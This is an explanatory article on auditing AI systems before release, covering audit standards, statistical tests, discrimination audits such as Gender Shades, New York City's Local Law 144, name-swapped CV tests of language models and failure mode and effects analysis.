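# Auditing AI systems before release

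## What is an audit before release?

An audit of an AI system is a documented examination against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion that others can check. The system might be software that ranks job applicants, a chatbot, or the filter a social network uses to remove illegal posts. An audit before release, or pre-deployment audit, finishes before the system reaches the people it will affect, while its makers can still change, delay or drop it. Some governments now require such audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists examples including the EU's AI Act, which provides for a "conformity assessment" of high-risk systems before they go on the market, and a New York City law that requires a bias audit of an automated hiring tool before an employer first uses it.

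### The parts of an audit

AI auditors borrowed the idea from older industries. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in ISO 9000:2015, the International Organization for Standardization's quality-management vocabulary. That standard defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. An audit therefore has four parts: an object, a standard, evidence and a conclusion. Writers on AI usually add a fifth, someone who can act on the result.

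An audit can examine a model, the product around it or the organisation that makes it. If the model scores CVs, an auditor can test it alone or audit the whole product, including the software that extracts text from the applicant's file, the cut-off score, and the screen on which a recruiter sees twenty names out of a thousand. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) applies a rule from aerospace that tests should be done at the level where the fault would arise. Testing the parts one by one will not find a fault that appears only when they work together. Most AI testing does not cover the full system. The paper cites a count in which about 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

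*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audits of the most capable general-purpose models cover the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. One reason is that a company can cause harm by using a model internally, even if it never offers the model to the public.

The standard can be a law, a contract, an industry norm or the company's own policy; ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow any of these. Its precision matters more than its source. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, ask for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from available evidence. "The model treats women fairly" is too vague to meet this requirement, but "The model selects women at no less than 80% of the rate at which it selects men"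 is precise enough, whether or not 80% is the right threshold. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, objects that much of the audit industry has developed without agreed standards of harm, which leaves companies free to audit for whatever threatens them least.

Evidence includes test results, documents, code and interviews. The auditor may run the tests or check tests that the developer ran. According to Lam and colleagues, running the tests guards better against rubber-stamping, but checking someone else's tests is cheaper and avoids having auditors assess their own work.

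The conclusion should be definite enough to act on, typically a pass or a fail on each criterion. It should also reach people with a say over the launch, because otherwise the launch goes ahead as planned. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) advises auditors to identify in advance the decision makers who can respond, and includes abandoning the product among the possible responses.

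### Benchmarks, risk assessments, certificates and monitoring

Several neighbouring activities share methods with audits, and people often use the words interchangeably.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that yields a score. A score of 87% becomes audit evidence once someone has set a passing score and shown that the questions measure what the standard is about. Developers can also tune a system to a known benchmark. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) illustrates this risk with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

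An audit checks whether a system meets a given requirement, whereas a risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and ranks the possibilities. The EU's Digital Services Act uses both. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their own risks every year, and independent auditors then check whether the platforms have met their obligations under the Act (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025, *Doing Audits Right?*).

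Certification is a possible outcome of an audit, though many audits end without it. A certifying body examines the object and, if satisfied, issues a statement on which others can rely. Monitoring begins after launch and follows the system in real use, so it can detect changes that no earlier test could have covered. Some authors distinguish "audit" from "assurance". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, uses "audit" for an examination of the technology only and "assurance" for one that also covers the development process. Most of the literature uses the terms more loosely.

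### What counts as release

The same system can be released several times. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, from deployers, who build it into something people use. The distinction also applies to narrower systems.

Suppose a software firm trains a CV-screening model and offers it to employers. This model release does not yet affect any applicants. Some months later, an employer switches on automatic ranking in its recruitment software, a feature release that affects applicants the same week. An audit before the model's release can use stored CVs, but it cannot cover the cut-off that each employer will later choose.

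New York City regulates the second event by barring an employer from using the tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to Cen and Alur, the city's rules require auditors to work from historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use by this employer or, in some circumstances, by others. Auditors may use test data, such as invented CVs, only where the historical data is insufficient. An audit done before one company first uses the tool can therefore rely on data about applicants the tool has already ranked elsewhere.

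On a platform that uses a moderation classifier, "release" can mean the publication of a single post, as well as the release of a model or feature. The classifier is a model that scores each uploaded post for the likelihood that it breaks a rule. The platform releases the model when it starts acting on those scores. It releases a feature when it opens, say, live comments to all users and screens them with the same classifier. Each post is released when it is published, and a large platform publishes millions of posts a day. An auditor can sample posts before publication (ex ante) or after moderation (ex post), but only the ex ante sample includes the posts that the classifier stopped.

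### The case for auditing early, and its price

Raji, Smart and colleagues observe that outside auditors tend to arrive after deployment, when the system has already harmed users and its developers may no longer be able to trace a fault to its source. Before launch, the team that built the system still has the training data and time to retrain. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that engineers have to correct a running system on a short deadline, which rules out full retraining. A later fix also doesn't help people the system has already harmed. If a faulty hiring model rejects an applicant, fixing the model doesn't give that applicant the interview they missed.

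Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. This is plausible if the reviewer has some power over the launch.

The drawback is that nobody has yet used the system in practice. The auditor observes how it behaves on chosen inputs and infers how it will behave on the inputs people send later, so a pre-deployment audit is partly a forecast. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, such forecasts go wrong when the data change, users adapt to what the system does, or people find uses that no one planned for. Applicants, for example, may learn which phrases raise their score and rewrite their CVs, making last year's CVs a poor guide to this year's.

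The system itself may also change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks once a developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. The early audit is still worth doing, but monitoring has to take over at launch.

### Who does the auditing

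In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system, as when the vendor's in-house fairness team tests the CV model. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a contract with the developer. It may be a customer, such as an employer that tests the tool before buying it, or a consultancy that the developer hires. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it enters the market.

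Internal auditors usually see more of the system than external auditors do, but they work for the company whose launch they might delay. Raji and colleagues describe cases of companies suppressing their own researchers' warnings.

The labels are inconsistent for an audit firm paid by the developer it audits. The AI Now Institute calls this a second-party audit. Cen and Alur call the firm "external" and keep "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place, as in financial auditing. AI Now counts journalists and academics who test systems uninvited as third-party auditors, while Raji, Xu and their co-authors note that by convention such work does not count as an audit. Finding out who chose the auditor and who paid is safer than relying on the label.

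Independence from the company may not be enough either. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) criticises New York's definition of an independent auditor because it covers only the auditor's relationship with the company. The proposed amendment would add minimum requirements for the evidence and for how much the auditor's own AI tools must differ from the system under test.

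### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the internal activity as the model processes an input, the code or the training data. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers.

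In the CV case, a black-box auditor can submit two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men.

Authors differ on what "white-box" access covers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to the system's own workings and uses "outside-the-box" for training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Despite its title, the paper is compatible with Cen and Alur's defence of black-box access, since they call it the minimum and agree that some audits need more. They argue that the same training data or code can produce many different models, so only the behaviour of the finished model is firm evidence about that model.

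### The statistical vocabulary

An auditor can't try every possible input, so they have to judge how the system behaves across all inputs from the ones they test. A small invented example will introduce the terms.

The population is every case that the conclusion is about, say the two million posts that users upload to a platform in a week. The sample is the part that the auditor examines, say 400 of those posts picked at random. Human reviewers find that the moderation classifier misjudged 20 of the 400, so its estimated error rate is 5%. Another 400 posts would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, and the 95% interval here runs from about 3% to 7%. If the auditor calculated such an interval for each of many samples, about 95 out of 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

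A null hypothesis is the claim that the auditor keeps unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur show that the auditor can start from the null hypothesis that the classifier complies with the standard or from the null hypothesis that it does not. Suppose that the standard allows an error rate of at most 4%, and the auditor finds 20 errors, which gives an estimated rate of 5%. If the null hypothesis is that the classifier complies, it passes, because a classifier with a true rate of exactly 4% would produce 20 or more errors in nearly one sample in five. If the null hypothesis is that the classifier does not comply, it fails on the same 20 errors, because an estimate of 5% gives no reason to reject that hypothesis.

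The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof, and it affects how the audited party behaves. New York's rules call for "statistically significant" audits without naming the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur argue that if auditors presume compliance, an employer does best to hand over as little data as possible.

A null hypothesis can also cover many groups at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that every sufficiently large subgroup meets the required threshold. This hypothesis is false if even one of these subgroups, such as posts in a particular language, fails to meet it.

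Auditors can make two kinds of error: failing a system that meets the standard (a false alarm) or passing one that does not (a missed fault). Suppose the standard allows an error rate of 4%, and the auditor presumes compliance and fails a classifier only if it makes 24 or more errors in a sample of 400. A classifier with a true error rate of 4% will fail in about 3 samples out of 100, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. But a classifier with a true rate of 6% will pass in nearly half of all samples. A pass therefore means that the auditor failed to reject the null hypothesis of compliance, which does not prove that the classifier complies. In this test, a pass gives the platform little evidence about whether its true rate is 4% or 6%.

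## What did audits for discrimination establish?

Researchers audited landlords and employers for discrimination decades before they audited software, and many AI audits still use the same methods. In the oldest, paired testing, two people who match in every relevant respect except one, such as race, apply for the same flat or job. A single refusal could have many causes, but if one group is refused more often over hundreds of applications, the trait that differs is the likely reason.

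### Paired testing in housing and hiring

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it to detect racial discrimination in housing. They aimed to estimate how common discrimination was among landlords, without drawing conclusions about any particular landlord.

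Employment records are poor evidence of discrimination. Two workers with the same schooling and experience may still differ in ways that employers notice but surveys don't record, so a gap in hiring has several possible explanations. Early hiring studies addressed this by sending pairs of trained testers to interviews. Researchers matched each pair on height, weight, age, dialect and dress, and coached them for days to behave alike. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan list the weaknesses of this method. Two people always differ in ways that researchers didn't think to match, and the testers know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they act. Testers are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can strongly affect the result.

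Their own experiment used invented CVs instead of human testers. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one CV of each kind a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white one, such as Emily Walsh. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically distinctive but which many people did not perceive as Black.

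Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials also helped white-named applicants more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% for weaker CVs to 10.8% for stronger ones, while the rate for Black-named applicants rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

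Employers favoured the white-named applicants for 111 advertisements and the Black-named applicants for 46, and treated the two groups equally for the other 1,166, mostly by calling nobody. If names made no difference, the 111 and the 46 should be about equal. They differ by (111 − 46) / √(111 + 46), or about 5.2 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

Because the names were assigned at random, they caused the gap in callbacks. It is less certain that employers were responding only to race. They may also have inferred social class from the names, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name. The study measured invitations to interview rather than job offers, and it covered only newspaper advertisements, which were one of several routes into work. Its design remains more useful than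 its figures, which describe two cities more than twenty years ago.

### From employers to platforms

In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made a similar comparison on Google. Penn HCI's *AI Auditing*, a set of course slides, reports that she found Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

A year later, Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms systematically and described five designs for doing so. They saw one large difference from housing audits, which sample many landlords, none of them important individually. A platform audit usually examines a single company, which has lawyers and a reason to object.

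In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Companies rarely permit this, spammers could exploit published code, and reading the code may not reveal what it does. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers disagreed in public about how it worked. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask users what a platform showed them, or ask them to share their search results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember, and without random assignment a difference between groups could have many causes.

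A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The method works for public information, but again nothing is randomised. A sock puppet audit is the closest to paired testing. Researchers use programs to impersonate users who differ in one trait, then compare what each user sees. A crowdsourced audit uses paid or volunteer people instead of programs.

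Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, largely for legal reasons. A lawyer had advised one of them that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021. Legal risk is mostly not a problem for an audit before release, because the developer can give the auditor permission. Test accounts also can't distort a service that nobody uses yet. A sock puppet audit is then the obvious choice, because it offers the most control.

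### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Paired tests show whether a decision changes with a trait, but not whether the decision was correct. For some systems, though, the auditor knows the right answer and can count mistakes.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, did this for commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, 86.2% in one case, so a system could fail on darker faces and still score well. They built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the skin types. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. *Gender Shades* reports these error rates:

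| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of each system's errors. Separate figures for sex and for skin type would therefore have understated the problem, and someone who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were ready for sale.

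Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone to check whether the errors might be due to worse photographs from the African parliaments. South Africa's pictures were sharp and consistent, and its members varied in skin type. Microsoft's system made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, so image quality can't fully explain the errors. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either, since it could be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

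*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the same three companies' systems in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates had fallen too, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the systems worse for everyone else. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, a smaller firm.

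This is decent evidence, though not proof, that publicly naming companies gets them to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how quickly unnamed companies were improving. The follow-up also showed that a company's own figures can depend on which answers it counts. IBM had announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of faces, while the outside test found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with a confidence score above 99%.

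IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. The fix for one task had not carried over to another, checking whether two photographs show the same person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated 189 algorithms on this second task in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

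### Three definitions of fairness, and why they conflict

The CV experiment compared how often employers selected people from each group, while Gender Shades compared how often systems made mistakes on each group. Equal selection rates and equal error rates are different standards of fairness, and a system can meet one while failing the other.

Take a hiring tool that gives each applicant a score S and then selects (D = 1) or rejects (D = 0). Let Y = 1 if the applicant would in fact do the job well, and call such applicants qualified. Write P(D = 1 | a) for the probability that the tool selects someone from group a. Three common definitions of fairness between groups a and b are:

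- Selection-rate parity: P(D = 1 | a) = P(D = 1 | b).
- Equal error rates: P(D = 0 | Y = 1, a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, b) for wrongly rejected applicants, and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, b) for wrongly selected ones.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) for every score s. In words, a given score means the same thing whichever group the applicant belongs to.

The problem arises when base rates differ, meaning that one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 35 in B. Suppose also that the tool gives only two scores, high and low, and selects everyone with a high score. The table shows three ways the tool could treat group B while its treatment of group A stays the same.

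| | Group A | Group B, equal selection rates | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 50 | 50 | 41 | 25 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 31 | 28 | 20 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 20% | 11% | 20% | 43% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| Share qualified among the selected | 80% | 62% | 68% | 80% |
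| Share qualified among the rejected | 20% | 8% | 12% | 20% |

Each version of group B matches group A on one standard and differs on the other two. Better engineering would narrow the gaps, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated and have equal error rates here. Even a perfect predictor would select 50 people from one group and 35 from the other.

If a group's base rate is p, and a tool selects a share t of its qualified applicants and a share f of its unqualified applicants, the group's selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. When t and f are the same for two groups, their selection rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)(t − f), which is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f. The share of selected applicants who are qualified is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), which is lower for the group with the lower base rate unless the tool never selects an unqualified applicant.

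The conflict surfaced in a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an audit by the news organisation ProPublica as having revealed racial bias in COMPAS. ProPublica had compared error rates for Black and white defendants. The company that sold the software replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, which is close to calibration. Both sides' figures could be correct, so the audit could not settle the dispute until someone chose a standard.

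In hiring, auditors cannot measure error rates directly, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Substitutes such as managers' ratings of past employees may carry the bias that auditors are looking for. Selection rates can be calculated without any performance data, which helps explain why employment practice relies on them so heavily.

### The four-fifths rule

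In US employment cases, the usual measure of discrimination is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and warrants further investigation. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb that has become ingrained in hiring practice, rather than a law.

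Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, so the employer fails. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 0.5. The result is 0.20 / 0.071, or about 2.8. If the employer treated men and women alike, a gap this large would appear about once in 200 samples.

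Suppose the employer selects 12 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women. The ratio is still 0.67, but z is only about 1.3, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would treat the two cases alike. With large samples, the same auditor could miss a real gap. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, which passes easily, but z is again about 2.8, so the gap is probably real.

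The impact ratio measures the size of a gap, and z measures how strong the evidence is that any gap exists. For the employer with 200 applicants, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.89, so the auditor can be fairly sure that women do worse but can't be sure that the true ratio is below 0.8.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City built its hiring software law around this ratio. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires yearly audits of tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces this requirement, as its commissioner told the City Council (Mayuga, 2025).

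If the tool selects people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. When 55% of men and 44% of women are above the median, the ratio for women is 44/55, or 0.80. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which would catch a pattern like the one in Gender Shades. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws would apply.

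Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since an employer may use no such tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The definition depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output, so two companies using identical software can have different obligations, and outsiders can't tell which of them the law covers. Investigators can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which is the situation the paper's title refers to. By November 2024 at least 116 audits were public, but that count doesn't show how many employers failed to comply either.

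Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, but these results may not be representative of hiring software in general. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says the researchers suspect that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. Employers have a financial incentive to do this. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit for much more money.

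The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed audits published by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The problem counts cover only companies that had published an audit, so they don't show how many employers should have published one and didn't.

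Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. Complaints are a poor way to find violations, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. *Null Compliance* attributes the reliance on complaints to the law itself, which it says gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department has that power but rarely uses it.

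One advantage of the law's narrow test is that anyone can recompute an impact ratio from four numbers. Sandvig and colleagues make a similar point about paired tests, which researchers keep simple enough for a judge to follow. The law's test also covers real applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* on the draft rules stresses that employers must account for how their systems behave toward the actual population of job seekers, which invented CVs can't show.

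The test covers sex, race and ethnicity but omits age and disability. In 2023, the federal employment regulator reached its first settlement in a case of algorithmic hiring bias. The software in that case rejected older applicants, which an audit under Local Law 144 would not have looked for. An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that selected at random would score close to a perfect 1. The law places the audit duty on employers, although vendors usually build the tools and hold the information an auditor would need to trace a fault. The law has produced public figures where there were none, but they are hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

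### Swapping names in a prompt

An employer can now rank applicants without specialised software by pasting the job description and each CV into a general-purpose language model and asking for a score out of ten. If that score counts for more than any other criterion, this use of the model can fall under Local Law 144, just as a purpose-built tool can.

Language models also make paired testing very easy. The auditor changes only the name on the CV, keeps the instructions and job description the same, and compares the answers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same CV under two names without arousing suspicion, so they relied on random assignment across many employers. An auditor can give both versions to the same model, as long as each conversation starts with no record of earlier ones. The test also wastes no employer's time and deceives nobody, which removes the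 main ethical objection to the older studies.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs, each once with a distinctively white name and once with a distinctively Black one. The model shortlists both copies of 270 CVs, neither copy of 640, only the white-named copy of 60, and only the Black-named copy of 30. It therefore shortlists 330 white-named copies and 300 Black-named ones, an impact ratio of 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the auditor treats the two totals as coming from unrelated applicants, z is about 1.4 and the gap is not statistically significant. Comparing the two copies of each CV instead gives a z of (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30), or about 3.2, which is strong evidence that the name affects the model's choices. The same calculation gave 5.2 for the employers in Boston and Chicago.

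Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs will disagree by chance. Chance disagreements should favour each name about equally often, so the auditor looks at the imbalance between 60 and 30 rather than the total of 90. The auditor should also fix the number of CVs in advance, because stopping as soon as the gap looks large requires a different statistical test.

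Other traits are harder to change without changing something else. Bertrand and Mullainathan signalled race with names rather than membership of a minority organisation because membership might also signal something besides race to an employer. Audits of models have the same problem. Adding a disability charity to a CV to signal disability also adds volunteering experience, and moving a graduation date back twenty years to signal age leaves twenty years of career to fill in. A fair comparison would give the other copy of the CV a similar charity, or a career of the same length. Names need checking too. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people what each name suggested to them, but a model may have learned different associations from its training data.

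A paired test that changes nothing but the trait on a CV still detects only a direct response to that trait. If a model marks down career breaks, it will mark down both copies of the CV equally, and the test will show no difference. Women may still be selected at a lower rate if they take more breaks. Detecting that gap takes selection rates for real applicants, which Local Law 144 requires, so an employer has reason to run both tests.

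Who should run discrimination audits depends on what is known about how the model will be used. Raman and colleagues decline to set a fixed outcome for general-purpose models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because fairness depends on context and a provider can't foresee every context. They would have providers study how design choices affect fairness, and deployers test their own uses. This is sensible when a model is released, because there is no job, applicant pool or cut-off score yet. Once an employer has chosen all three, the objection to a fixed threshold is much weaker, because the employer can test the prompt it plans to use on CVs for that job.

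## How does a company audit a system before launch?

A company that wants to test its computer vision model before launch has to decide which tests to run, who runs them and what happens if the model fails. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a five-stage procedure for auditors inside the company. They call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Their main example is an invented consultancy, Company X, which has adopted five principles, including privacy and non-discrimination. Its client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants its photo booths to take the picture when the customer smiles.

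### Five stages and a photo booth

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it could harm. They do little work on the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors then produce an ethical review, which should draw on independent experts and people from marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment, which rates how severe the possible harms are. These documents help the company decide whether the project fits its principles. At this point the photo booth looks harmless, because the worst expected outcome is an unhappy or excluded customer.

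In the next stage, mapping, the auditors interview engineers and managers, record who is responsible for what, and write an overview of the system. They also start a list of the ways the product could fail, which determines what they will test first. For the booth, they realise that the camera may not respond to customers from cultures with different norms about smiling, or to people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people.

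In the third stage, artifact collection, the product team supplies its documents and the auditors check them against a list to see whether they have enough to start testing. The two most important documents are the model card, which states a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes how the team collected its data and who is in the data. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it or write it themselves. In the example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. The model card includes a warning that someone could misuse the software by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

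The auditors run most of their own experiments in the fourth stage, testing. They choose inputs that might trigger the failures on their list, and enter the results in a chart that combines likelihood and severity into a rating of high, medium or low. The company uses the chart to decide which problems to deal with first. Company X learns that the booth works worse for some underrepresented groups, and that collecting images of faces puts its privacy principle at risk.

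In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles, finish the risk analysis, and work with the engineers to write a plan for fixing the problems. They keep all the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and summarize it in a report. Leadership uses the plan and the report to decide whether to launch. Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, turn the smile trigger off by default, and ask customers on screen for permission to use it. It could then approve the booth. A second invented client wants software to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Company X might delay or cancel that project.

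Both the company and the findings are made up, so we can't tell from the example whether the procedure catches faults that an ordinary engineering team would miss. But it does show that some of the best fixes lie outside the model. Switching the trigger off by default requires no retraining, and an auditor who looked only at error rates would probably not have suggested it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

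The list the auditors start during mapping is a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the method first appeared in a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to examine ethical risks in large commercial AI systems.

A team goes through a product part by part and writes down how each part could fail, why, and what would happen if it did. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). Ten is the worst score on each scale, so a 10 for detection means the planned checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (S × O × D) and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

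The scores need written definitions, or two people will use them differently. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) defines the bottom of the occurrence scale as a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases and the top as a failure in more than 5%. Its detection scale runs from a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that a failure goes unnoticed to a more than 1 in 5 chance.

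An invented analysis of the CV-screening model might begin like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewards phrases copied from the job advertisement | Weaker applicants move up the ranking | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Model marks down career breaks | Fewer women reach the shortlist | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Software garbles CVs with two columns | Qualified applicants get low scores | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |

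Suppose the team gave career breaks a 6 for detection because it planned a paired test with swapped names, then remembered that such a test misses this kind of fault. Raising the score to 9 lifts the product from 240 to 360 and puts career breaks first, as would a score of 7, which gives 280. If the team instead plans to compare selection rates for men and women, it might lower the score to 2. The product then falls to 80 and career breaks drop to last place, although the model is the same. Because the product depends on the audit plan as well as the model, a team should recalculate it whenever the plan changes.

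A more basic objection is that the multiplication has no clear meaning. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team had scored the career-break failure 9 instead of 8, the three failures would still be in the same order of severity, but the product for career breaks would rise to 270 and overtake the one for copied phrases.

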